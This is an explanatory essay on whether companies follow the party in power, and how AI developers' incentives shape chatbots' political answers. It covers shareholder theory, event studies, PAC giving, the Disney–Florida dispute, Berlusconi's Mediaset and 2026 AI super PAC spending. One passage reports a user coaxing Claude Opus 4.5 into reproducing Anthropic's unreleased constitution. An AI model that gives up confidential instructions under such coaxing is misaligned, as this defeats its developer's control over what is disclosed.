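# Do companies follow the party in power? Shareholder incentives, corporate politics and the values of AI models

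## Companies, shareholders and how an AI model gets its values

Companies take part in politics when they give money, lobby officials, speak in public or decide what to sell, and researchers disagree about what determines the side they take. Some think companies stay neutral, because taking sides loses them customers and therefore profit. Others think companies move towards the party in power, meaning the party that holds the presidency or the majority in Congress, because a government can help or hurt them. A third view is that companies follow the investors, customers and staff they depend on, and a fourth is that the founders and owners who control a company decide for themselves, whatever the pressures on them. These views lead to different predictions about how the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI) will have their products answer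 questions about abortion, immigration or a sitting president. It is unclear how far short-term shareholder interest explains the outcome, and most of the evidence comes from the United States.

### What shareholders own

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders can usually vote for the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Managers run the business, and shareholders who dislike how they run it can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

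Shareholder value is what a company is worth to its shareholders, usually measured by the share price. The idea that firms should maximise it has been the dominant normative theory of the firm for more than half a century, according to *Politics and Finance*, a research review by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), which credits Milton Friedman's 1962 writing with popularising it. In the theory's pure form, companies have no political role, because voters elect politicians, politicians make policy, and firms earn what they can under that policy. The review treats this as an idealisation, since real firms also try to influence policy. Some companies also have legal duties beyond serving their shareholders. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

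The share price influences managers' decisions mainly through their pay. Boards pay executives partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price, so a chief executive with $50 million of stock loses $5 million when the price falls by a tenth. A low price also means the company must sell a larger part of itself to raise the same sum, and it can attract a buyer who would replace the managers. Technology companies give stock to employees well below executive level. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Someone who works on how Claude answers political questions may therefore have a personal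 stake in the price.

### Short-termism

Short-termism means giving near-term profit or share price more weight than the company's long-run value justifies. A manager can care about the share price without being short-termist, because in principle the price is the sum of all the profits investors expect, with later ones discounted. For example, a share that will earn $5 a year forever is worth $100 to an investor who wants a 5% return, and next year's $5 accounts for less than $5 of that. If a manager damages later profits to improve next year's, the price should fall. Short-termism therefore requires a further problem, such as investors being unable to see the later damage, or the manager expecting to sell their shares and leave before it shows.

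A company's political decisions can look the same to an outsider whether they are short-termist or ordinary profit-seeking. Suppose an AI company changes its chatbot's answers to win a government contract worth $200 million in profit. If the change drives away customers whose business was worth $500 million over the following years, the decision is short-termist. If it drives away $50 million of business, the decision is ordinary profit-seeking, and a patient owner would have made it too.

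Critics of American business often blame short-termism on quarterly reporting, though how common short-termism is remains in dispute. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, proposed letting listed companies file reports twice a year instead. A White House official praised the plan as a step away from "short-termism", according to the law firm Keating Muething & Klekamp's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting*. The SEC argued that managers would be less distracted from running the business, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because it would not affect earnings calls and earnings releases, whose timing companies choose for themselves, as the SEC's chairman noted in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for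 Semiannual Reporting* (2026). A group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

### How a company acts politically

Money is the most familiar route to political influence. US law bars companies from giving their own funds to federal candidates, so many run a corporate PAC (political action committee), which collects money from staff and passes it to candidates. Companies may also pay for political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate. Some of this spending is hard to trace because it goes through groups that need not name their donors. Executives and employees also give in their own names. Much of this giving is thought to buy access to officials rather than a particular vote.

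Lobbying means paying people to put the company's case to officials directly. All interests together spent $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $14.8 billion spent on federal elections, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by Akey and colleagues. Companies also hire former officials, appoint directors with political experience, give to charities that later comment on proposed rules, and start or stop making public statements.

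Finally, companies make product decisions, such as which books a retailer stocks, which posts a social network removes and how a chatbot describes a disputed election. Political alignment means that a company's spending, statements or products shift towards one party's positions. One can shift without the others. For example, a company can give equally to both parties while its product changes in one party's favour, or court a president with donations without changing its product.

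### Event studies

If siding with a government pays, investors should bid up the shares of companies that do it. An event study tests for this by comparing what a share did when some news came out with what it would probably have done anyway. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard procedure. The researcher fixes a short event window, often the day of the announcement and the day after. From an earlier period, for example the previous 120 trading days, the researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market. The usual tool is the market model, a straight line:

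expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.4, endorses a candidate on a day when the market falls 0.5%. The model predicts that its shares will fall 0.7% (1.4 × 0.5), but they fall 1.0%. The abnormal return is −1.0% − (−0.7%) = −0.3%, or −30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The company loses $1 billion in value that day, of which the market accounts for $700 million and the abnormal return for $300 million.

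For a single company, the $300 million is hard to distinguish from ordinary share price movements. In MacKinlay's more favourable case, the typical daily abnormal movement (the standard deviation) is 2%, more than six times the effect in the example. Averaging over many companies reduces this noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. MacKinlay calculates that with 20 companies and a true effect of 0.5%, the usual test detects the effect only about 20% of the time, and that it takes more than 60 companies to reach a 50% chance. By the same arithmetic, an effect of 0.3% needs about 170 companies. An effect of 2% can be detected almost every time with only 20. A small study that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that politics has no effect on shareholder value.

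Political news creates further problems for event studies. Ekkayokkaya stresses in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) that the event date has to be the day the market first learns the news. Investors usually see elections and laws coming. If they already give a candidate a 70% chance, and victory would be worth $1 billion to a company, the victory itself raises the company's value by only $300 million, because the share price already included the other $700 million. MacKinlay says event studies have worked less well for regulatory change for this reason. An election also moves the whole market, so subtracting the market's movement removes part of the effect, a problem EventStudyTools describes in *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events*. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing companies, such as donors to the winner with donors to the loser.

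Even a clean result measures only what investors believed, and they may have been wrong. Such a result also requires publicly traded shares, which Anthropic has had only since November 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for much longer, but its share price reflects search advertising and cloud computing as well as its chatbot.

### Five places where values enter a model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that composes text piece by piece using patterns it has learned from examples. Its developer can shape its political answers through the training data, training on ratings, written behaviour guidelines, the system prompt and output filters. These methods differ enormously in speed and cost, which matters when judging a company's motives, because a company that wants to please a new government this week cannot do so by retraining its model from scratch.

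**Training data.** The model first learns to predict the next word across a large collection of web pages, books and other text, and absorbs the opinions and framings in them. Frazier notes in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that the choice of data may alter what the model later produces. A developer that drops some news sites or gives others more weight could shift the model's answers, though it would be hard to predict by how much. Changes at this stage are the slowest and most expensive, because a full training run for a leading model takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers therefore mostly change the data when they build a new model. Outsiders can see very little of the data, because companies tend to describe it only in broad categories.

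**Training on ratings.** Next the developer has people, or another AI model, judge the model's answers, and adjusts the model so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. The raters' politics and the instructions they follow can both affect the result. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits, and published several of them in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One is to try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A further round of this training typically takes days or weeks and costs far less than starting again, but its effects are hard to control. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can teach behaviour the developer did not intend. Unless the company releases the ratings, outsiders have to infer a change from the model's answers.

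**Behaviour guidelines** are the developer's written rules for how its model should answer, used in training and testing. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, published as *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to generate training examples and rank answers. Rewriting a rule is easy, but the new wording has little effect until the developer trains the model on it. OpenAI usually writes its rules for up to three months ahead and says that training may lag behind them.

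Outsiders can read a company's intentions most easily in its guidelines, if it publishes them. OpenAI's public Model Spec includes a commitment that bears directly on shareholder interest, which is that OpenAI means to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI also lists keeping its "license to operate" among its goals. But publication can come late. A user coaxed Claude Opus 4.5 into reproducing much of Anthropic's constitution weeks before the company released it, as Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Published guidelines also don't necessarily cover everything, and OpenAI does not present the Model Spec as a record of every internal policy.

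The **system prompt** is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message. Changing it takes minutes, costs almost nothing and requires no retraining. At about 3:15 one morning in May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

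Developers also use the system prompt to correct problems that training missed and to address later events. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) describes an instruction not to overuse the word "honestly" as a "hot fix". Willison quotes another prompt, with instructions for Claude to be accurate and not offer personal opinions when discussing US export controls imposed after its training data ended.

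Outsiders can often see these changes, though seldom all of them. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident. Anthropic publishes dated versions of Claude's. By comparing them, Willison (2026) spotted a long new passage on copyright within days of news that music publishers were suing the company, as described in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. But Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and chats with web search turned on use others, as it states in *System prompts*. The published prompt also does not apply to products that other businesses build on Claude. Those businesses can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so two products using the same model may treat the same political question differently.

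An **output filter** is separate software, often a smaller AI model, that checks the user's question or the draft answer and can block it, replace it or send the request elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards concern dangerous uses, but a company could apply the same technique to questions about a candidate in the week before an election. Adjusting an existing filter can take hours. Building a new one takes longer, but far less time than training a new model. The public usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model's training.

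Federal agencies can find out more about a language model than the public can. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), covers federal purchases of language models. Depending on how an agency plans to use a model, it may ask the seller about training, system prompts and the kinds of output that filters restrict, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

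## The case that companies stay neutral

The argument for neutrality usually starts from managers' duty to shareholders. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, described a corporate manager as an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He argued that a manager who puts company money into a social cause spends other people's money. It comes from shareholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise, or staff if wages fall, and any of them could have given to the cause themselves. Friedman compared such spending to taxation by an unelected official. He also doubted that managers would be good at pursuing social causes, since running a company well does not make someone an expert on inflation, for example. He didn't think they could keep doing it either, because shareholders can dismiss them and customers and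 staff can go elsewhere.

Friedman accepted spending that served a company's long-run interest, such as a large employer paying to improve a small town's amenities or its government, even if the company passed this off as social responsibility. A political donation that brings in more than it costs meets the same test. His argument therefore rules out only political activity that loses money, and the case for neutrality depends on the further claim that taking sides usually loses money.

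The usual argument that companies stay neutral is that large ones have customers in both parties. Suppose a phone company with 10 million customers, half from each party, endorses a candidate. If 3% of the customers on the other side leave, it loses 150,000 people. To break even, it has to attract 150,000 new customers who like the endorsement, but it already serves many of the people who might. A small company with few customers to lose could gain more than it loses.

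There is some evidence that customers react to companies' politics. In an experiment by Panagopoulos and colleagues (2020), consumers were more likely to prefer retailers whose campaign giving matched their own party, and less likely to prefer those whose giving did not. Investors who expect customers to leave may mark down the shares of a company that makes partisan statements. But the experiment doesn't clearly favour giving to both parties. *Hedging on the Hill* (Christensen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a reason that might backfire, because customers who want a shop loyal to their party may dislike one that funds both.

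### Indifference, balance and silence

People who call companies neutral can mean that they are indifferent, balanced or silent. An indifferent company has no preference between the parties and cares only about how their policies affect its profits. A balanced company donates to both parties. A silent company donates to neither and takes no public position.

A company can be one of these without being the others. In 2024 the drug company Merck gave $2,500 to each party's caucus in each chamber of Alabama's legislature, $10,000 in all, according to its *U.S. Corporate Contributions January* (2025). (Some states, unlike the federal government, let companies give their own money to politicians.) These donations were balanced, but they don't show whether Merck is indifferent, because a company might prefer one party and give to the other as insurance.

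The campaign group Public Citizen calculated in *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* that cryptocurrency, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies had already put $294 million into the 2026 midterm elections. The money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. These groups back candidates of both parties who suit their industries, so their funders may be close to indifferent between the parties, but they are not silent. A coal company, by contrast, might care intensely about who wins and never say so.

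### Companies that give to both parties

The best evidence of balance comes from corporate PACs. Meli (2024), in *Are Companies Realigning Toward the Democratic Party?*, studied how more than 1,200 of them divided their money between the parties in each of the seven election cycles from 2010 to 2022. A roughly equal split was the most common pattern. PACs in defence, professional services and transport tended to be less partisan than those in construction, energy and manufacturing. The study was published by the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who manage companies' relations with government.

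Among companies that leaned towards one party, more leaned Republican, even when Democrats controlled Congress. Giving shifted towards Republicans when they held both chambers, but did not shift correspondingly towards Democrats when Democrats held both. If every company were indifferent between the parties, each party should have received similar support when in power, so at least some companies probably have a preference.

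The overall totals are fairly even too. According to the Federal Election Commission's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025), corporate PACs gave $85.2 million to Republican candidates for federal office and $66.5 million to Democrats in 2023 and 2024. These totals are weaker evidence of neutrality than Meli's company-by-company figures, because they would look much the same if half the companies gave only to Republicans and half only to Democrats. The commission's figures also show that about 94% of the money went to sitting members, so companies were mostly supporting people already in office rather than trying to replace them.

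The largest corporate donors have not always split their money evenly between the parties. HeraldNet's *Top corporate PACs heavily favor Republicans* reported that 245 of the 268 corporate PACs that had given at least $100,000 in the 2004 elections gave most of it to Republicans. This count exaggerates how partisan the companies were, because it treats a 55–45 split the same as a 100–0 split. Still, 245 to 23 is very lopsided, and Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress at the time.

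PAC donations also don't show what companies say in public. Hersh and Shah (2025), in *The Partisan Realignment of American Business*, surveyed corporate leaders and found they widely believed that companies increasingly align with Democrats, including on core policy priorities. Meli found that companies' PAC donations were no more likely to favour Democrats in 2022 than in 2010, after allowing for a company's size, its past preferences and the politics of its home state. These findings could both be right if companies' public statements moved left and their PAC donations did not.

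### Companies that give nothing

Most companies don't give to political campaigns. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) report in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* that roughly 95% of publicly traded US companies have never contributed to one. The share depends on which companies researchers include and how they match donation records to them. Christensen and colleagues matched PACs to companies by hand, partly to catch those run by subsidiaries under other names, and their averages imply that a company had given within the previous six years in about 18% of cases.

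Companies may abstain mainly because politics isn't worth the money, rather than because of their customers. In *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, Buzard, Canen and Saiegh (2025) found that lobbying reduces the risk a company faces from policy changes, but that influencing policy is expensive and the returns diminish rapidly. Few companies expect to gain enough to lobby. If the same holds for donations, many silent companies might start giving if they had more at stake.

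The people who run a silent company may still donate in their own names. Teso (2020), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, matched 263,668 directors and senior executives of 11,478 US companies to donation records from 2000 to 2014 and found that about 29% of these people had donated. Some of this giving seems to have served the company, since executives became 13% more likely to donate to a member of Congress once that member joined a committee that mattered to their industry. The 95% figure therefore overstates how many companies keep out of campaign finance.

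### Political hedging

If giving to both parties protects a company, its share price should be steadier. Christensen and colleagues tested this by scoring how evenly each company's PAC spread its support over the previous six years:

political hedging = 1 − |R − D| / (R + D)

Here R and D are the numbers of Republican and Democratic candidates the PAC gave to. A company that supported 30 Republicans and 20 Democrats scores 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A company scores 1 if it splits evenly and 0 if it gives to only one party or gives nothing.

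The sample had 34,782 observations, each covering one company in one election cycle, from 8,325 companies between 1998 and 2016. Christensen and colleagues measured volatility, or how much a company's share price fluctuated in the year after an election, excluding movements it shared with the market and its industry. They compared each company with itself in other cycles and held constant the number of candidates it supported, so the result would reflect balance rather than the amount of giving.

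An increase of one standard deviation in hedging went with 1.96% lower volatility. This is a small effect, a reduction of 0.84 percentage points for the typical company, whose volatility was about 43% a year. The reduction was larger when government policy was more uncertain. Christensen and colleagues suggest that contacts in both parties give a company better information about coming legislation and more chance to shape it. Utilities, which governments regulate heavily, hedged the most, with an average score of 0.46. Business equipment companies, a category that includes computers and software, hedged the least, with an average of 0.06.

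Cautious companies may both spread their donations between the parties and run steadier businesses. To address this, Christensen and colleagues looked at the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's proposal to limit carbon emissions from power plants, which sharply divided the parties. On days between June 2014 and October 2015 when Congress discussed the plan, the shares of energy and utility companies became more volatile relative to other companies' shares, but the increase was smaller for companies that had hedged by donating to both parties. When the researchers picked the days and companies at random instead, this protective effect did not appear in 98% of 1,000 attempts. Using single days matters because the oil price collapsed in the same period, which would have made energy shares more volatile over the year whatever Congress did.

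The amount of protection hedging gave is less clear. According to the published coefficients, debate days raised the volatility measure by about 0.004 for an energy company with a score of 0 and about 0.003 for one with a score of 1, both relative to unhedged companies in other industries. The effect in the headline result is larger, in large part because hedged companies in those other industries became more volatile on the same days.

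Even if hedging steadies the share price, shareholders may not gain much. One company's ups and downs matter little to an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies, and far more to a chief executive whose wealth is mostly in that company's stock. The study also doesn't support silence, since companies that gave nothing score the same as those that gave to one party. A separate check on companies that gave produced similar results, which suggests that giving to both parties goes with a steadier share price than giving to one. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, companies choose whether to hedge, so the study cannot fully establish that hedging is the cause.

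### Can indifference lead to alignment?

The main objection to the view that companies stay neutral is that an indifferent company has good reason to court whoever governs, because only the party in office can grant the permits or contracts it needs. Since the company does not mind whose positions it supports, it will support the government's whenever it stands to gain more than it loses. A company with political convictions might hold out for longer.

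Donors seem to follow power. Fouirnaies and Hall studied 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 and found that interest groups shifted considerable sums to legislators who gained power over procedure. Party control matters too. House Democrats' share of corporate PAC money fell from 54.5% in 1992 to 30.0% in 1996, after they lost their majority, according to *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective* (Milyo, Primo and Groseclose, 2000). AI companies have also paid to be on good terms with a new government. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

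A company that doesn't care which party governs still has a reason not to side with the one in power, because power changes hands. If it expects the other party to return in four years and remember who supported it, it will want to keep both sides happy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly hosted a fundraiser for the Democratic senator Mark Warner after the inauguration. A company that cares mostly about the next few quarters has less reason to keep both sides happy, so short-termism should make alignment with the party in power more likely. There is some evidence that donors think ahead. In an earlier version of their paper, Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) found that interest groups stopped courting the legislators who assign committee seats once term limits had shortened careers.

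Defenders of the neutral view reply that buying access is different from adopting a party's values. Milyo and colleagues call PAC money "an entrance fee, rather than a bribe". They note that the average corporate PAC gift was just $700 in one study of the largest PACs. They also cite studies that account for the views of legislators and their voters and find no sign that donations bought votes. A company can pay for access to both parties without agreeing with either. Corporate donations after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 are also hard to read as approval. *Principled Pragmatism* (Meli and Gawehns, 2025) found that PACs at Fortune 500 companies gave significantly less after the attack but still favoured party leaders and members of key committees.

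However, a donation can help a party whether or not the donor shares its values. *Either with Us or Against Us* argues that researchers should judge the influence of donations by party, because Democrats and Republicans now vote as blocs and compete above all for majorities. A company that funds a friendly Republican on the tax committee also helps the party win the House, which gives it more power to set immigration policy. Companies also can't separate access from values if officials want something other than money. If a president wants a social network to change what it removes, the network can only agree by changing its product.

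### What neutrality would mean for an AI model

A company that sells a chatbot to the general public has customers in both parties. It also sells to businesses, many of which would not want a customer service assistant with opinions about abortion. If the neutral view is right, companies will therefore build models that avoid taking sides, either by refusing political questions or by setting out each side's best arguments. Refusing hurts a chatbot company more than silence hurts a shop, because a chatbot that won't answer a question about a tax proposal is a worse product. So the neutral view implies that companies will mostly prefer balanced answers. Anthropic's aim that nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal fits this prediction, but a company that valued even-handedness for its own sake could have the same aim.

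The neutral view's prediction about what happens after an election is easier to test. A chatbot has the same customers the day before and the day after a new president takes office, so its answers should not change, even if its developer has just donated to the inauguration. Competing chatbots sold to the same public should also give broadly similar answers. If models moved towards each new president's positions while their users' opinions stayed the same, that would count against the neutral view.

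The prediction that companies stay neutral is weaker where the parties disagree about facts. A model that treated both sides' claims about who won the 2020 election as equally credible would be less useful to anyone who needed a correct answer, but a correct answer pleases one party more than the other. The prediction is also weaker for a small developer, which has few customers to lose and might make more money from a chatbot built for one side.

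## The case that companies follow the party in power

Governments award contracts, approve or block mergers, set tariffs and choose whom to investigate. Opposition politicians can criticise a company, delay a bill or threaten to retaliate once they return to office, but they can't cancel a company's contracts in the meantime.

Even a slight influence on these decisions can be worth a lot. Suppose a merger would add $2 billion to a company's value. A $1 million gift pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by more than 0.05 percentage points. If criticising the president makes regulators five percentage points more likely to block the merger, the criticism costs shareholders $100 million on average, and customers who approve of it are unlikely to bring in that much extra business. Even a company with no political convictions therefore has a reason to switch sides when a different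 party takes power.

### Disney and Florida

The best-known recent American example of punishment comes from a state government. In early 2022, Florida's Republican-controlled legislature was considering a bill to ban teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity through third grade, when children are eight or nine. Disney, which runs a huge resort in the state, at first took no public position. After employees protested, its chief executive, Bob Chapek, publicly opposed the bill and paused the company's political donations in Florida. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill, Disney said it wanted the law repealed.

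Disney's resort lay in a special district that the state had created in 1967. Landowners there elected the board, so Disney in effect controlled its own building permits, roads and fire service. In April 2022 the legislature voted to abolish the district. In 2023 it decided to keep the district but let the governor appoint the board. Disney sued, calling this retaliation for its speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2024, and Disney settled its remaining disputes with the new board that March.

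The district had nothing to do with schools, but the governing party could take it away and the Democratic minority could not stop it. Disney's past donations to legislators who backed the bill did not protect the company. The episode doesn't fit the theory perfectly, though, because Disney knew who governed Florida and still spoke out when its staff wanted it to.

### What a majority is worth

Donations to members of Congress allow a more systematic test, because the majority party changes while many members stay in office. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills reach a vote. If companies want access to power, they should give more to the same politician once that politician's party wins the majority.

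*How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?* (Cox and Magar, 1999) used the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, to test whether companies follow the party in power. Cox and Magar compared what each member received from political action committees (PACs) before and after the change, since the Republican total would have risen simply because there were more Republicans. They estimated that being in the House majority was worth about $36,000 per member in donations from corporate and trade association PACs, after allowing for factors such as committee seats and voting records. In the Senate, a majority was worth more in dollars but less as a share of what senators raised.

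Moss (2021), in *Institutional Effects on Lobbyist and PAC Spending*, repeated the test for the House in 2007, 2011 and 2019 and found that the effect had lasted. Business PACs favoured members moving into the majority each time, whether the new majority was Democratic (2007 and 2019) or Republican (2011). Being in the majority was worth about $63,000 per member on average, an increase that Moss attributes partly to the rising cost of elections. Labour unions' PACs responded to the change only in 2011, and PACs organised around a cause did not respond at all. Business donors therefore seem to care more than these other donors about who holds power.

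Corporate PACs' shift toward the party in power was especially clear in 2007, when Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. Republicans had received about two-thirds of corporate PAC money in the previous Congress, but Democrats received 48% in 2007, according to Roll Call's *A Shift in Corporate PAC Giving in 2007* (2008), which used filings covering 70% of the year's total. General Electric's PAC raised the Democrats' share of its giving from 37.5% to 53%, and the defence contractor General Dynamics raised it from 40% to 58%. A General Electric spokesman said the company wanted to make sure it was "speaking to the right people". The railway Union Pacific doubled the Democrats' share to 40% but attributed this more to a reorganisation of its lobbying.

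Politicians also asked for the money. John Dingell, the new Democratic chairman of the House energy and commerce committee, told about 50 lobbyists that he would be watching PAC contributions and expected more for Democrats, according to Roll Call's *PACs' New World*. Republicans had tracked companies' giving in the same way when they were in charge. Some of the shift was therefore a response to pressure, as the theory predicts, but that makes the donations poor evidence of what companies believed.

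Companies give a larger share of their money to Republicans in power than to Democrats in power. Republicans received 72% of corporate PAC money in the two years after they took Congress in 1994, while Democrats received less than half in 2007, after they won it back. Meli's figures for 2010 to 2022 show the same asymmetry. In Roll Call's figures, a change of control shifts roughly 15 to 20 percentage points of the money, but Republicans still get slightly more than half when Democrats run Congress. Companies' desire for access to the party in power explains the shift well, but not why the Republicans' share is higher to begin with.

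Moss found that lobbyists spend more when Republicans are in power. This may be because companies prefer Republican policies, such as lower corporate taxes, or because they expect a better return from lobbying a party that sympathises with them.

### Advertising on Berlusconi's channels

Evidence from Italy suggests that companies will also change their ordinary business decisions to please a government. Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister three times between 1994 and 2011 while controlling Mediaset, the country's main private television network. Italian law did not require him to give up control. A company that wanted his goodwill could increase his personal profits by moving its advertising from the public broadcaster, RAI, to Mediaset.

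DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues (2016), in *Market-Based Lobbying*, first worked out what should happen if companies did this. Suppose companies in regulated industries value a Mediaset advertising slot by an extra amount *b* while Berlusconi governs, because they hope for favours, and that these companies make up a fraction *r* of all advertisers. The number of slots is fixed, so the extra demand raises the price:

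price increase ≈ b × r

If *b* is €1,000 and half of advertisers are in regulated industries, the price rises by about €500. Regulated companies still benefit overall and buy more slots. Other companies buy fewer because they face the higher price without expecting any favours.

The researchers compared this prediction with quarterly advertising figures for 22 industries from 1993 to 2009. They asked Italian economists to rate how much each industry could gain from government policy, without telling them what the ratings were for, and ten replied. Mediaset's share of the money advertisers spent on the two broadcasters rose by 1.5 percentage points when Berlusconi was in power, after adjustment for audience size and long-term trends in each industry. The share rose in all 11 industries the economists rated as having the most to gain, and in 6 of the other 11. Telecommunications and finance,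 where companies depend heavily on licences and regulation, shifted the most.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the 1.5-point change was worth more than €1 billion in profit to Mediaset over Berlusconi's time in office. Audience size doesn't explain the change, because Mediaset's viewership stayed fairly steady.

The timing also bears on short-termism. DellaVigna and colleagues calculated how likely Berlusconi was to be in power over the following five years, and found that advertisers responded to who was prime minister at the time rather than to that likelihood. Companies that wanted a lasting relationship might have kept advertising on Mediaset while he was in opposition and likely to return. But advertising only while he was in office need not have been short-termist if favours went only to companies that were paying at the time.

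The study didn't observe any favours, and it can't rule out that companies advertised because they feared punishment, though they were following power whether they hoped for favours or feared punishment. Italy was unusual, however, because spending on ordinary advertising went to the prime minister's own business. The companies changed where they advertised, but the study gives no sign that they changed what their advertisements said.

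### Technology companies and the 2025 inauguration

Private donors pay for most of the festivities around a US presidential inauguration, and the law sets no limit on their gifts. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) reported net donations of $240.6 million. Donald Trump's first inauguration raised $106.7 million, then a record, and Barack Obama's in 2009 raised $53.2 million, according to Fortune's *Here’s Who Donated to President Trump’s Gigantic Inauguration Fund* (2017).

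Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* lists gifts to the committee of $1 million each from Adobe, the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron, the AI search company Perplexity, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in addition to the gifts from Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Brennan Center found that Sam Altman of OpenAI also gave $1 million, his largest direct political contribution. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. This is the company's only disclosed federal contribution.

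An inauguration gift always goes to the winner, so it can't show whether the donor would have preferred someone else. But it is unlikely that so many competing companies independently came to admire the same president in the same few weeks. Several had practical reasons to seek good relations with him, including antitrust cases against Google, Amazon and Meta and export controls on Nvidia's chips. The gift was also a trivial expense for most of the companies. Steps with larger consequences for the company, such as Meta's decision that January to end fact-checking in the United States, are better evidence of political alignment.

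### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The midterms tested whether AI companies would also help Republicans, who held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, keep their majorities. Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated the industry's election spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats.

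Leading the Future's main backers are investors in AI companies and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who dropped plans for a second large gift, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Meta set up its own super PACs, described in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

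| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Stan |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Leading the Future | $25 million | Stan |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, announced in February 2026 | WYSU |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Public First | $1 million | Sledge |
| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project, which supports both parties and opposes state AI bills | $45 million | Axios |
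| Meta | Forge the Future (for Republicans) and Making Our Tomorrow (for Democrats) | $65 million in total | Axios |

AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, Sledge notes. Such a restriction has limited effect if it frees up the recipient's other money for campaigns.

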